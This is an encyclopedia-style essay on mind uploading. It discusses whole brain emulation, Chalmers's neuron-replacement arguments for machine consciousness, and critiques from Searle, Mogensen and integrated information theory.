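# Uploaded human minds: whether they would be people, and whether they could form most of a galactic civilisation

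## What an upload is

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a human mind from a living brain to a computer. The idea has long appeared in science fiction, and since the 1980s some roboticists, economists, neuroscientists and philosophers have treated it as a serious possibility. An upload might be a person who deserves decent treatment. Because computers can copy whatever they run, there might one day be a great many uploads, perhaps more than there are biological humans.

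In *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could lose its future, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an upload as a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer that emulates the computational processes of the original neural network. He needed the term for one scenario, in which the first upload makes itself vastly more intelligent, takes over, and stops everyone else from following.

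The definition requires the mind to run on a computer, which rules out a brain transplanted into a robot body and a living brain with electronic add-ons. The computer must also emulate the brain's own processes, so a program that merely talks like a particular person does not qualify. This second requirement assumes that brains work by computing, at least in the respects that matter for having a mind.

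The word "transferred" can mislead because it suggests that the mind leaves the brain. Uploading sends information from a brain to a computer, and information can be in two places at once, so a scan that spared the brain would seem to leave one mind in the brain and another in the computer. Bostrom (1998) had been more guarded in a draft answer for an online FAQ, where he raised the question of survival conditionally, for readers who think that "the essence of yourself is information".

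Bostrom mentions memories, skills, values and consciousness (subjective experience) only in the sentence after the definition, where he lists what a *successful* uploading process would preserve. They are a test of quality, and a computer could meet the definition but fail that test if it ran the emulation with half the memories missing or with nobody experiencing anything. The more natural reading of "a mind" in the definition is whatever remembers, plans and talks, whether or not it has experiences. If the word already implied experience, it would be odd to list consciousness as a mark of success. Neither sentence mentions rights or moral standing, or says that the upload would be the same individual as the human who was scanned. The definition alone therefore doesn't establish that uploads are people.

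### Emulating a brain, a mind, a particular mind

The usual technical approach to making an upload is whole brain emulation, which means scanning one brain in detail and building software that behaves as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop, is still the standard reference. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes this research, reports that a group aims to publish an updated version.

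The roadmap depends on the difference between simulating and emulating. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results, as when a laptop program runs an old video game by imitating the original console's chip. Sandberg and Bostrom define both terms formally. Suppose a system's state x changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs yield the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

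Brains would probably fail a strict version of this standard. As few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically, magnifying tiny differences, and no copy starts in exactly the same state as its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An upload that met this requirement would do things the original might well have done, though not exactly what the original would have done.

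They then distinguish three grades of emulation. A brain emulator is software that models the states and dynamics of a brain in fine detail. A mind emulation is a brain emulator good enough to produce the "phenomenological effects of a mind", meaning experience. A person emulation is a mind emulation of one particular mind. "Person" here refers to a particular individual and implies nothing about moral standing. A generic human mind pieced together from scans of many brains would not be a person emulation, but it might still be a person in the moral sense.

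The vocabulary shifts a few pages later, where the roadmap sets out levels of success and attaches "person emulation" to the ability to fill a social role. The upper levels are these:

| Level of success | What the emulation has to do |
|---|---|
| Functional brain emulation | Produce basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep |
| Species-generic brain emulation | Produce the full range of human behaviour and learning |
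| Individual brain emulation | Resemble one particular brain more than any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| Social role-fit ("person") emulation | Fill a human role such as a job; at the limit, pass for the original among people who knew the original |
| Mind emulation | Have experiences of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| Personal identity emulation | Continue the original mind, so that someone facing the scan could rationally care about the result as about their own future |

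Sandberg and Bostrom say they do not know how the last three levels relate to one another or to the levels below, and they confine their analysis to the lower ones. They give the example of a material copy of a brain, matched particle for particle, which would appear to meet every criterion on the list except, possibly, personal identity. More precise engineering would not obviously make the copy meet that criterion.

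The engineering relies on the assumption that one can copy a brain without understanding it. One would need a database of the parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but one would not need to know why a given patch of cortex has the layout it has. This would work only if there is some level of detail, perhaps that of synapses or of chemical concentrations, below which the finer workings make no difference to the larger ones. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack it.

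### Three ways out of the brain

How the information leaves the skull matters a good deal to the person inside it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three procedures.

Destructive uploading takes the brain apart, so the original does not survive. In one version, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model of neural behaviour.

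Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece while the brain keeps working. A microscopic device attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to do what the neuron does and then replaces it, perhaps sending the processing to a computer by radio. The device then moves on to the next neuron, until every neuron has been replaced. The subject could be awake throughout. Chalmers uses this scenario to argue that uploads would be conscious.

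In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records a living brain in enough detail to capture the activity of its neurons and synapses, and the biological human survives. The human and the upload are then both candidates for being the original person. Chalmers did not expect such a scanner in the near future.

Sandberg and Bostrom think the first uploads will probably be made by dismantling the brain to scan it. A living brain is hard to scan because it moves. In cats, breathing alone shifts the tissue by 300 to 950 micrometres. Magnetic resonance imaging was the only noninvasive method they thought might work even in principle, but the drift of water molecules limits its resolution to several micrometres, and the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, roughly a hundred times finer. They also doubt that gradual replacement would come first, since the device would have to read a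 changing organ and connect to it at the same time, and anyone who could build it could more easily scan a dismantled brain. Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safest method and is unsure whether he would survive the destructive one that will probably arrive first.

These pictures are older than the word "upload". In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people swapping their brain cells for synthetic ones without a break in consciousness. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and adapted it for a shorter article, *After Life* (Moravec 1989). In his version, a robot surgeon models the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain, and the patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the model. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon connects the model permanently, removes the tissue and goes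 a layer deeper. At the end the skull is empty, and the patient wakes in a new body, able to change how fast they think and to make copies of themselves.

Hanson (1994), an economist, asked in *If Uploads Come First* what would happen to the labour market if people learned to copy brains before they learned to write software as intelligent as humans. He concluded that, because a copied worker needs no upbringing or training, the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could make hardware for them, if somebody was willing to pay.

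### Chatbots, and minds designed from scratch

A language model trained on a dead man's letters and messages may imitate his phrasing well enough to unsettle his widow, but it is not an upload. In the notation above, the training data are a sample of the outputs O. Training fits any internal rule that reproduces them, and nothing pushes that rule towards f, the rule his brain followed.

Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that a recording of everything a person senses and does could yield an emulation. A lifetime of such recording comes to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. The brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed among 10^22 possible connections. Just specifying which of these connections exist would take about 28 bits per synapse if the pattern were random, or some 3 × 10^15 bits in total, more than ten times the size of the whole recording.

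Human brains share a plan, and Chalmers relies on this when he discusses what he calls reconstructive uploading. A superintelligent machine with someone's writings, videos, genome and medical scans might use that shared plan to infer much of what the records leave out. It might even produce something close to a functional isomorph, a system whose parts interact in the same pattern as the parts of the original brain. Such a system would be at least a borderline upload because of its internal organisation, which today's chatbots lack no matter how well they imitate someone.

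An upload and an artificial mind designed from scratch are both digital minds, meaning minds that run on a computer, but they are made differently. Hanson compares uploading to porting a program to a new machine, which someone can do without understanding the program, and creating artificial intelligence to writing a new program. A designed mind is not copied from anyone, so there is no question of whether it is the same person as someone who lived before.

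A machine that behaves like a human without copying a human brain is a harder case than an upload for anyone who wants to show that computers can be conscious. Bostrom's argument in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001) requires conscious computers, but he assumes only that copying the processes of a human brain in fine detail, for instance down to individual neurons, would be enough to produce one. He does not assume that a program would be conscious if it behaved like a human in every situation. A person could accept his assumption and still be unconvinced that a fluent machine built on other principles is conscious.

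### Four questions that people run together

The sentence "One day most people will be uploads" raises four separate issues, though it sounds like a forecast about technology. It assumes that uploads would be conscious and that they would be people, and it states that they would be the majority. Many listeners will also infer that they themselves might be among the uploads.

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Whether an upload would be conscious depends largely on whether functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on causal organisation and not on the material that carries it, just as a spring trap and a glue trap are both mousetraps because of what they do. If functionalism is true, so is substrate independence, the claim that the same mind, consciousness included, could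 run on different materials. Substrate independence could also be true without functionalism. Bostrom assumes only that a suitably programmed computer would in fact be conscious, whatever the deeper reason.

Many properties do not carry over to a simulation. As Chalmers observes, a simulated rainstorm is not wet, though a simulated computer really is a computer. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, and if they are right, even a flawless emulation would have no experience. Chalmers sides with the functionalists, partly because nobody can explain how neurons produce consciousness, just as nobody can explain how a computer would.

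Whether an upload would be a person is a question about moral status. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. A dog has it, so kicking a dog wrongs the dog and not only its owner. A person, as the word is used here, has the full moral status that we normally give to adult humans. Finding that uploads were conscious would not by itself make them persons, since most people think that a mouse is conscious and that its pain matters, but not as much as their own. Legal personhood is separate from moral status, and a company can own land and sue even though people don't think it can suffer.

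Personal identity is what makes someone at one time the same individual as someone at another time. The child in an old school photograph is you, despite sharing hardly any of your opinions. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Being exactly like someone is therefore not enough to be that person. An upload could be conscious, and a person with full rights, even if the human who was scanned no longer existed.

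How many uploads there could be depends on energy, hardware and demand, so one can estimate it without any view about consciousness. But the estimate will be a count of running emulations, and turning it into a count of people requires answers to the other questions, including whether a thousand copies of one woman are a thousand people or one.

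## The argument from replacing neurons one at a time

Nobody has a device that detects consciousness, so anyone who thinks that an upload would be conscious has to argue for it. The best-known argument starts from gradual uploading, in which small devices take over from a patient's neurons one after another, and asks when the patient's experience could go missing. Philosophers were already discussing such cases in 1980. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, worked them into the version that people still argue about. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts.)

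Chalmers concludes that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experiences. He calls this principle organisational invariance. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state and the system's outputs depend on the current states and inputs, but not what the parts are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine what the system would do in any situation, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain. The two systems must also be in matching states at the time, since a sleeping twin does not share the experiences of the twin who is awake.

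### The argument step by step

Chalmers imagines a basketball game with shouting fans, players in bright red and yellow, and a spectator, here called Dave, who has a throbbing headache.

1. Suppose that a silicon system could share Dave's functional organisation and yet have no experience at all. Call this system Robot.
2. Replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip that does the same local job. It converts the arriving electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, computes a response, and converts that back. Then replace a neighbouring neuron, wire the two chips directly together, and carry on until no neurons remain. The final system is a copy of Robot.
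3. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the neuron did, so Dave's organisation never changes, and neither does anything he says or does.
4. Dave begins with vivid experience and, by the supposition in step 1, ends with none. Either his experience disappears at a single replacement or it fades over many.
5. Sudden disappearance is very implausible.
6. Fading is very implausible too.
7. The supposition is therefore probably false. Dave's experience stays throughout, and Robot has it as well.

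Chalmers rejects sudden disappearance because it would make a whole field of experience depend on one neuron out of about 10^11. Surgeons could then switch Dave's experience off and on by swapping that neuron for its chip and back again. Supposing that the neuron is special doesn't avoid the problem. In a later version of the argument, Chalmers replaces the critical component in ten smaller pieces, and repeats this until either the loss turns out to be gradual or consciousness depends on something tiny. No known fundamental law of physics has jumps like that.

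The possibility that experience fades gradually is harder to dismiss. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series. Where Dave sees bright red, hears a roaring crowd and has a headache, Joe sees tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a twinge. But Joe has Dave's organisation, so he still exclaims at the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. If believing something depends on how one's brain functions, he also believes what he says. When people's experience fades as they fall asleep, their functioning changes too, whereas Joe can still sort shades of red that all look the same to him. He would be awake and rational but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, and Chalmers thinks we have good reason to believe that conscious beings are not like that.

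The argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Chalmers denies that he is reasoning this way. He allows that consciousness might fade by degrees, and he objects to the middle cases because the people in them would be badly mistaken about their own experience.

### Could a rational person be that wrong?

Some blind patients, those with Anton syndrome, insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients have impaired reasoning and make things up, whereas Joe reasons as well as Dave does. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports the philosopher Ned Block's rejoinder that Joe's introspection is misfiring completely, which on a natural reading is a malfunction. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by defining health in terms of functional organisation, but the dispute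 is about whether functional organisation settles everything about the mind.

Block is right about the definition. But the two cases differ, because a doctor can show that a patient with Anton syndrome is mistaken by holding up a few objects, while nobody could show that Joe is. Whether that makes Joe's error less likely or only harder to find depends on how closely one already thinks experience and function are linked.

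John Searle suggested that the patient might know he was going blind, and listen in horror as his own voice reported seeing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could correspond to this knowledge or horror, because his remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did.

Other critics defend sudden disappearance. Mogensen points to evidence that ordinary consciousness may come in separate frames, with gaps that nobody notices because nobody is there to notice them. If so, an experience that blinked on and off would be less outlandish than Chalmers makes it sound. Mogensen also describes a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez, published in 2024, in which the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

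dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L tracks the number of active neurons. As L falls, H settles at slightly lower values until L passes a critical point, −1/4 in this equation, where H is still about 0.7. Below that point the only resting value left is zero, so the loss of one more neuron can be enough to extinguish the experience. Mogensen is unpersuaded. The two philosophers give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation, and H still slides through the values between 0.7 and zero on its way down. Dave would have a spell of faded experience after all, although it might be a short one.

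### Dancing qualia

If the fading argument works, it shows that Robot has experiences of some kind, but Robot might still see blue where Dave sees red. People partway between the two could see intermediate colours without being wrong about much, because colours they called bright, or different from each other, would look that way to them.

Chalmers gave a second argument about this possibility in the 1995 paper and again in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Suppose that Dave sees an apple as red and Robot sees it as blue, and divide the series between them into ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue, so at least one pair of neighbours in the series must have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, let the pair be Dave and Bill, who has silicon in one small region where Dave has neurons. Now suppose that Dave also has a copy of Bill's silicon circuit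 in his head as a backup, with a switch that transfers control between the two circuits.

Before anyone touches the switch, Dave sees red. Afterwards he is physically just like Bill, apart from an idle lump of neurons, so he sees blue. If someone flipped the switch back and forth while Dave stared at the apple, his qualia would dance between red and blue. He would notice nothing, because his organisation is the same in both positions and any surprise would require a difference. Chalmers considers this much harder to believe than Joe's predicament. He adds that if material alone could make such a difference, everybody's qualia might be dancing already, since the molecules in a neuron change constantly while the neuron keeps doing the same job.

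van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let’s Dance!*, accept that it would be absurd for someone to experience dancing colours and report no change. They deny that the setup produces such a person. The switch alternates between two physical systems, one with a carbon visual cortex and one with a silicon cortex, which share the rest of a brain and a body. One system's experience differs from the other's, but it does not follow that either system experiences a *difference*. To do that, they suggest, a system would have to recollect how things looked before.

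Chalmers had partly foreseen this. He limits the swap to about a tenth of the brain because replacing half might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. If colour vision depends mainly on a small patch of cortex, the swap could be much smaller still, and it is hard to believe that each flip of the switch would bring in a different subject. But the point about recollection still holds. Dave's memory of how the apple looked a second ago has the same functional role in either position of the switch, so he can't use it to check whether the colour has changed. This weakens the dancing argument more than the fading one, because Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, and that error doesn't depend on memory. Chalmers first thought the dancing argument was the stronger one, but Mogensen notes that he had changed his mind by 2010.

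### Borderline consciousness

Mogensen's own reply offers a way to deny that Robot is conscious without accepting that experience either suddenly disappears or fades. Let E be Dave's vivid experience of the game, and number the series from X₁ (Dave) to Xₙ (Robot). On this view, early members definitely have E and late ones definitely do not. There is no fact of the matter about whether those in the middle have E, but they definitely have no other experience, such as a pink and muffled one.

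On this account, nobody ever has a faded experience. Experience doesn't vanish at a particular neuron either, because it is not true of any neighbouring pair that the first has E and the second lacks it. And nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about what their experience is like, so the account is consistent with Chalmers's principle about rational subjects.

Mogensen compares the series to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one speck at a time. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue, but it is never a statue of Plato. Somebody who thinks that consciousness is a pattern of activity in living brains can treat Joe in the same way. The whole pattern is still there, but it is unclear whether the thing that has it still counts as a brain.

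The first of the reply's two assumptions is that consciousness can have borderline cases. Chalmers and some other philosophers have the intuition that it can't. Mogensen answers that animals evolved from single cells by small steps, which makes it hard to believe that a sharp line separates conscious from unconscious life. He also thinks that insisting on a sharp line comes close to begging the question against people who identify consciousness with brain activity, since "brain activity" is plainly vague.

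The second assumption, holism, is easier to attack. Suppose the surgeons replace all of Dave's visual neurons first. A biological theorist would presumably say that Joe now hears the game but sees nothing. In that case, Joe is badly wrong about himself, and Chalmers's argument applies again. Mogensen avoids this by assuming that the activity that encodes sounds is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern. Joe then has all of Dave's experiences if the whole pattern counts as brain activity and none if it doesn't, unless there is no fact about whether it counts.

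Chalmers accepts a form of holism, with caveats, so it would be hard for him to object. Others reject holism because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But people may not be able to report such activity, which suggests that even healthy people can have experiences that introspection doesn't reveal. That undermines step 6 for a different reason.

Mogensen claims only that a biological theorist can keep denying that Robot has experience without accepting much that is implausible, not that he has shown the denial to be true. That is still a setback for Chalmers, who aimed to show that the denial requires accepting something very implausible.

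### Halfway through

Suppose the surgeons replace Dave's neurons in 100 steps, 1% (about a billion) at a time. At step 50 a friend asks him what colour the uniforms are. The chips guarantee that he says "bright red", so the competing views differ only over what he experiences when he says it.

| View | Dave's experience at step 50 | Is his report right? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational invariance (Chalmers) | As vivid as at the start | Yes |
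| Sudden disappearance | Vivid if the critical neuron is still in place, otherwise none | Yes, or nobody is there to be right |
| Fading | Muted, perhaps pink for red | No, and he cannot tell |
| Searle's variant of fading | Shrinking or gone dark | No, and he knows it but cannot say so |
| Borderline consciousness (Mogensen) | No fact about whether it is vivid or absent; definitely not muted | No fact about that either |

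In 2006, Bostrom suggested that Joe's experience might be exactly like Dave's but that there is *less* of it, much as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do. Mogensen replies that this only postpones the question. If the quality of the experience never changes however little of it remains, Robot is conscious, but if the last of it disappears at the final step, experience has still disappeared suddenly.

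### If neurons do something that no computer can

Steps 2 and 3 assume that a chip can do whatever a neuron does. The physicist Roger Penrose speculated in 1989 that effects of quantum gravity play a part in thinking and that no computer could calculate them. Chalmers points out that his principle of organisational invariance could still be true in that case, because it applies only to systems that share a brain's organisation, and silicon would not be one of them if it could not share that organisation. Some philosophers suspect that only neurons and their supporting cells could ever do what neurons do, and the principle is compatible with that too.

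This defends the principle, but it doesn't show that uploads are possible, since that requires a computer to reproduce what neurons do. Chalmers (2012) argues separately that a computer could, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993. As far as anyone knows, computers can calculate the consequences of the low-level laws of physics to any accuracy, and brains consist of parts that obey those laws. Penrose speculated that quantum gravity might be an exception, but Chalmers says that he gave no argument for this and that current physics doesn't support it. Penrose also appealed to Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent formal system leaves some arithmetical statements unprovable, and claimed that humans can see the truth of such statements anyway. Chalmers replies that people could do this for every system only if they could tell whether any given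 system was consistent, and there is no reason to believe they can.

Digital computers also round numbers off, while quantities in the brain may vary smoothly. Chalmers thinks this rounding is harmless because the errors would be much smaller than the brain's own noise, and Sandberg and Bostrom's relaxed standard for emulation also allows errors smaller than that noise. Strictly speaking, the resulting system is an isomorph of a brain slightly different from Dave's.

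### From a chip in the skull to a program

At step 100, Dave has about 10^11 chips in his head, each in its own place and wired to its neighbours. Most proposed uploads would instead run on a general-purpose computer, where a neuron is a set of numbers in memory. A processor reads the numbers, calculates new ones and writes them back.

Chalmers bridges the gap with more replacements. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny worker who does its job. The workers then take over one another's neurons, keeping written records of each, until a single worker runs the whole system from marks on paper. If every merger preserves the pattern of dependence between the parts, it is as implausible that experience would fade here as it was with chips. The experiences would belong to the system as a whole, so the worker wouldn't feel Dave's headache any more than a processor would.

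The argument now depends on what it takes for a physical system to have a given organisation, which the 2012 paper defines. It describes the organisation as a list of components, [S¹, S², S³, ...], with a rule for how each component's next value depends on the current values and the inputs. A physical system implements this organisation if each component can be matched to a separate part of the system, most naturally a distinct physical region, so that the physical states reliably cause one another in the way the rules require.

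To follow the rules reliably, a system must be one that would also have followed them from any other starting state. A recording of Dave's brain activity, played back in the right order, therefore doesn't implement them. This requirement also resolves the worry that any wall contains enough jiggling molecules to count as running any program. With 1,000 components of ten possible values each, there are at least 10^1000 conditions to satisfy, and a wall won't satisfy them by chance. A properly written brain emulation would satisfy them, because the numbers for each neuron are stored in memory and change according to the rules.

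In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, a commentary on that paper, Harnad (2012) objects that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. Chalmers holds that computation copies any property that depends on organisation alone, and that his replacement arguments show consciousness is such a property. The arguments are less secure for a program than for chips in a skull. Each chip acts directly on its neighbours, but after the mergers everything passes through one worker or processor, and an operating system may move the numbers around while the program runs. Chalmers's definition treats the route by which one part affects another as irrelevant. Supporters of integrated information theory, who think the physical wiring is what counts, would say that the mergers destroyed the organisation that mattered. They would then have to accept that Dave's experience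 faded or vanished during the mergers without his noticing, so the argument still has some force against them. But the two sides no longer start from an agreed description of what stayed the same.

Uploads might also run much faster than brains, and nobody could plug such a fast circuit into living tissue to test for dancing qualia. Chalmers suggests slowing the circuit down first. But a change of speed alone might alter experience, a possibility he finds arbitrary but cannot exclude.

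### What a thought experiment can settle

Chalmers calls his reasoning a plausibility argument, not a proof. It concerns the laws of nature in our world. Joe may well be conceivable, as a world without relativity is, and Chalmers claims only that we should not expect anyone like him to exist. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument does not explain *why* organisation brings experience with it, and a dualist could accept all of it.

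Chalmers imagines carrying out the experiment on himself, with the switch installed in his own head, and reporting that the apple stayed red throughout. He grants that this would not be proof, but thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute. But this evidence seems weak, because the chips ensure that he gives the same report whether or not his experience changes, so the report cannot favour either hypothesis. The experiment could show that the chips are good substitutes for neurons, which is worth knowing, but the argument already assumes this.

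The same goes for public opinion. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave as they always did, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He is probably right about what people would believe, but they would believe it just as firmly if the chips did not preserve consciousness.

Chalmers compares his scenarios to Schrödinger's cat, which did not refute any interpretation of quantum mechanics but was awkward to explain under all of them. In the same way, any theory of consciousness has to account for Joe. The case for uploads relies on the premise that rational people are seldom badly wrong about their own experience, and all the evidence for that premise comes from people whose brains are made entirely of living cells.

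## Theories on which a computer would not be conscious

Chalmers's argument relies on readers finding it hard to believe that Dave's experience could fade away while he kept talking about it. Some theories of consciousness imply that this would happen, and their supporters accept this. Others imply that the replacement could never go as smoothly as Chalmers supposes. All of these theories make consciousness depend on something in the brain that a program would lack, though they disagree about what that is.

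### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses an English rulebook to look up which characters to send back. Chinese speakers find his replies sensible. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands neither the questions nor his replies. He concluded that no program could produce understanding merely by running.

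Searle's Chinese room argument has little bearing on uploads as it stands, because a rulebook for answering questions need not resemble a brain. But some of his first critics offered the brain simulator reply, which imagines a whole brain emulation, a program that copies, synapse by synapse, the activity in a native Chinese speaker's brain. They argued that anyone who denied that this system understood Chinese would have to deny that the speaker did too.

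Searle answered by imagining that the man in the room operates a vast set of water pipes, with a valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. A rulebook tells him which valves to open, and answers in Chinese come out at the far end. The man understands no Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand it. He held that the pipes reproduce the pattern of neural firing but not the brain's causal power to produce mental states, which is what matters. He left open whether materials other than neurons could have that power.

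The argument depends heavily on that sense of absurdity. If each of the brain's 10^14 or more synapses passed on one signal a second, and the man could turn one valve a second, he would need at least three million years to reproduce one second of the speaker's thought. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a system like that. A visitor who toured a living brain and watched ions move in and out of its cells wouldn't see any understanding there either.

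To those who say that the whole system understands Chinese, Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he is the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. This reply is less convincing if the rulebook emulates a brain than if it is a phrase book. The man would be carrying around someone's childhood memories and political opinions. He couldn't report them in English, but anyone could learn them by asking him in Chinese. It is at least as natural to think that his head now contains a second mind as that nobody in there understands Chinese. He is in the same position as Chalmers's last worker, who runs Dave's brain from marks on paper without feeling Dave's headache.

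Searle also argued more formally that programs are syntactic, meaning that they are rules for handling symbols by their shape, and that syntax is not sufficient for meaning. Chalmers parodied this argument in his 1996 book by pointing out that recipes are syntactic too, and syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, yet people can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. A computer running a program has causal powers that the program on paper lacks, but whether those powers are the ones needed for consciousness is still open.

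### Simulating and duplicating

Searle objects that people who believe in conscious computers confuse a simulation with the real thing. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. This shows only that simulating something sometimes reproduces it. He needs his replacement arguments to show that simulating consciousness does too.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a simulation of a thing is guaranteed to produce that thing only if computation is sufficient for it. Computation is sufficient for another computation but not for digestion, which needs food. People sometimes object that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth replies that this assumes the simulated person feels anything. He is right, but citing the storm as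 evidence that uploads would not be conscious also assumes the answer, because it assumes that experience, like wetness, requires more than computation.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that certain functional roles and certain biological parts occur together whenever humans are conscious, so evidence from human brains doesn't show whether consciousness depends on the roles, the parts or both. Searle never specified the causal powers he thought consciousness requires, so his theory doesn't settle the question either. The other theories are more specific about what a program lacks.

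### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, starts from experience and works towards the brain. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Christof Koch (2014) list features that they take every experience to have, and for each feature they propose a matching requirement on the physical system that has the experience. One feature is unity. Someone who reads HONEYMOON has one experience of the whole word, not one of HONEY and another of MOON. Unity requires a system whose parts, acting together, constrain its past and future states more than they would if the connections between them were cut. Integrated information, written Φ ("phi"), measures this difference.

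We can work out an early version of the measure by hand. Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last state at every tick of a clock. If A is now on and B is off, then one tick ago A was off and B was on. The pair's present state rules out three of the four possible past states, which amounts to two bits of information. If we cut the wires between the switches and set each one by tossing a coin, neither switch's state gives any information about the past. The separate parts therefore supply zero bits, and Φ is the difference, 2 bits.

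If each switch instead copies its *own* last state, the pair's current state still determines its past state exactly, and so still provides two bits of information. But each switch provides one of those bits by itself, so cutting the pair in half loses nothing and Φ is 0. Later versions of the theory also count what a state implies about the future and consider every combination of parts. They use the cut that makes the least difference.

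On Tononi and Koch's theory, a system is conscious only if it has more integrated information (Φ) than any system that overlaps with it. Two people in conversation form a system with some Φ, but each brain has much more, so the pair does not have a mind of its own. One of Tononi and Koch's diagrams shows a network made up of five small groups of elements. Each group has a Φ of 0.19 and the whole network has only 0.03, so each group would have a tiny experience of its own and the network as a whole would have none.

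Tononi and Koch expect that a computer as a whole would not be conscious, whatever program it runs. They argue that a simulated brain has only simulated Φ, just as a simulated star doesn't bend the space around the machine. Whether anything there is conscious depends on the physical transistors. Each transistor affects only a few others, so they suspect that a computer breaks up into many tiny systems, each with very little Φ and existing on the timescale of the machine's clock. If they are right, an upload on such a computer could write love letters without being conscious.

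They say only that they "suspect" this, and nobody can calculate Φ for a whole computer or brain. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) works through a toy case in which a very simple computer simulates a small integrated system. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), the computer's causal structure is fundamentally different from that of the system it simulates. This establishes that faithful simulation doesn't always preserve Φ. Extending the result to a data centre is an extrapolation, though a plausible one if the theory is true.

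Chalmers has asked why integrated information theory doesn't count the virtual brain as conscious. The theory's supporters say to examine a system at every level of description and keep the one with the most Φ, and at some level the computer looks like a brain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports his question and a reply on the theory's behalf, which is that Φ depends on the physical connections, including those to idle parts, and not on what a machine can run virtually. Under Chalmers's own definition, by contrast, the physical route from one part to another doesn't matter.

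### Brain-like hardware

On Tononi and Koch's theory, an artificial brain, even one made of silicon, could be conscious if its physical parts affected one another as neurons do. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) also defends the distinction between what a system does and what it experiences. Neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from nervous systems, are the obvious candidates. In the most promising kind, each artificial neuron would be a separate circuit with its own physical links to many others, all working at once. But many neuromorphic chips use one digital circuit to simulate a large number of neurons in turn, so their physical parts do not affect one another as neurons do.

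The same applies to Dave, whose experience could survive if every chip in his skull were wired to its neighbours as the old neuron was. If instead each device sent its work by radio to a central computer, the system with the most Φ would presumably shrink to whatever living tissue remained, and then break up. Chalmers thought a sudden change of this kind very implausible, but supporters of integrated information theory already accept sudden changes. Tononi and Koch predict that if somebody gradually weakened the 200 million fibres joining the two halves of a brain, a tiny change would at some point turn one mind into two.

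### Is integrated information the right quantity?

The theory seems to imply that the wrong things are conscious. A light sensor attached to one bit of memory has a little Φ, and Tononi and Koch accept that it feels like something to be this circuit. They compare it to matter one degree above absolute zero, which still holds some heat. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a more awkward case. A big enough grid of simple logic gates could have more Φ than a human brain, even if it did nothing anyone would call thinking. Tononi agreed, and accepted that the grid would be conscious. Anyone who finds that incredible has a reason to doubt the theory, including what it implies about uploads.

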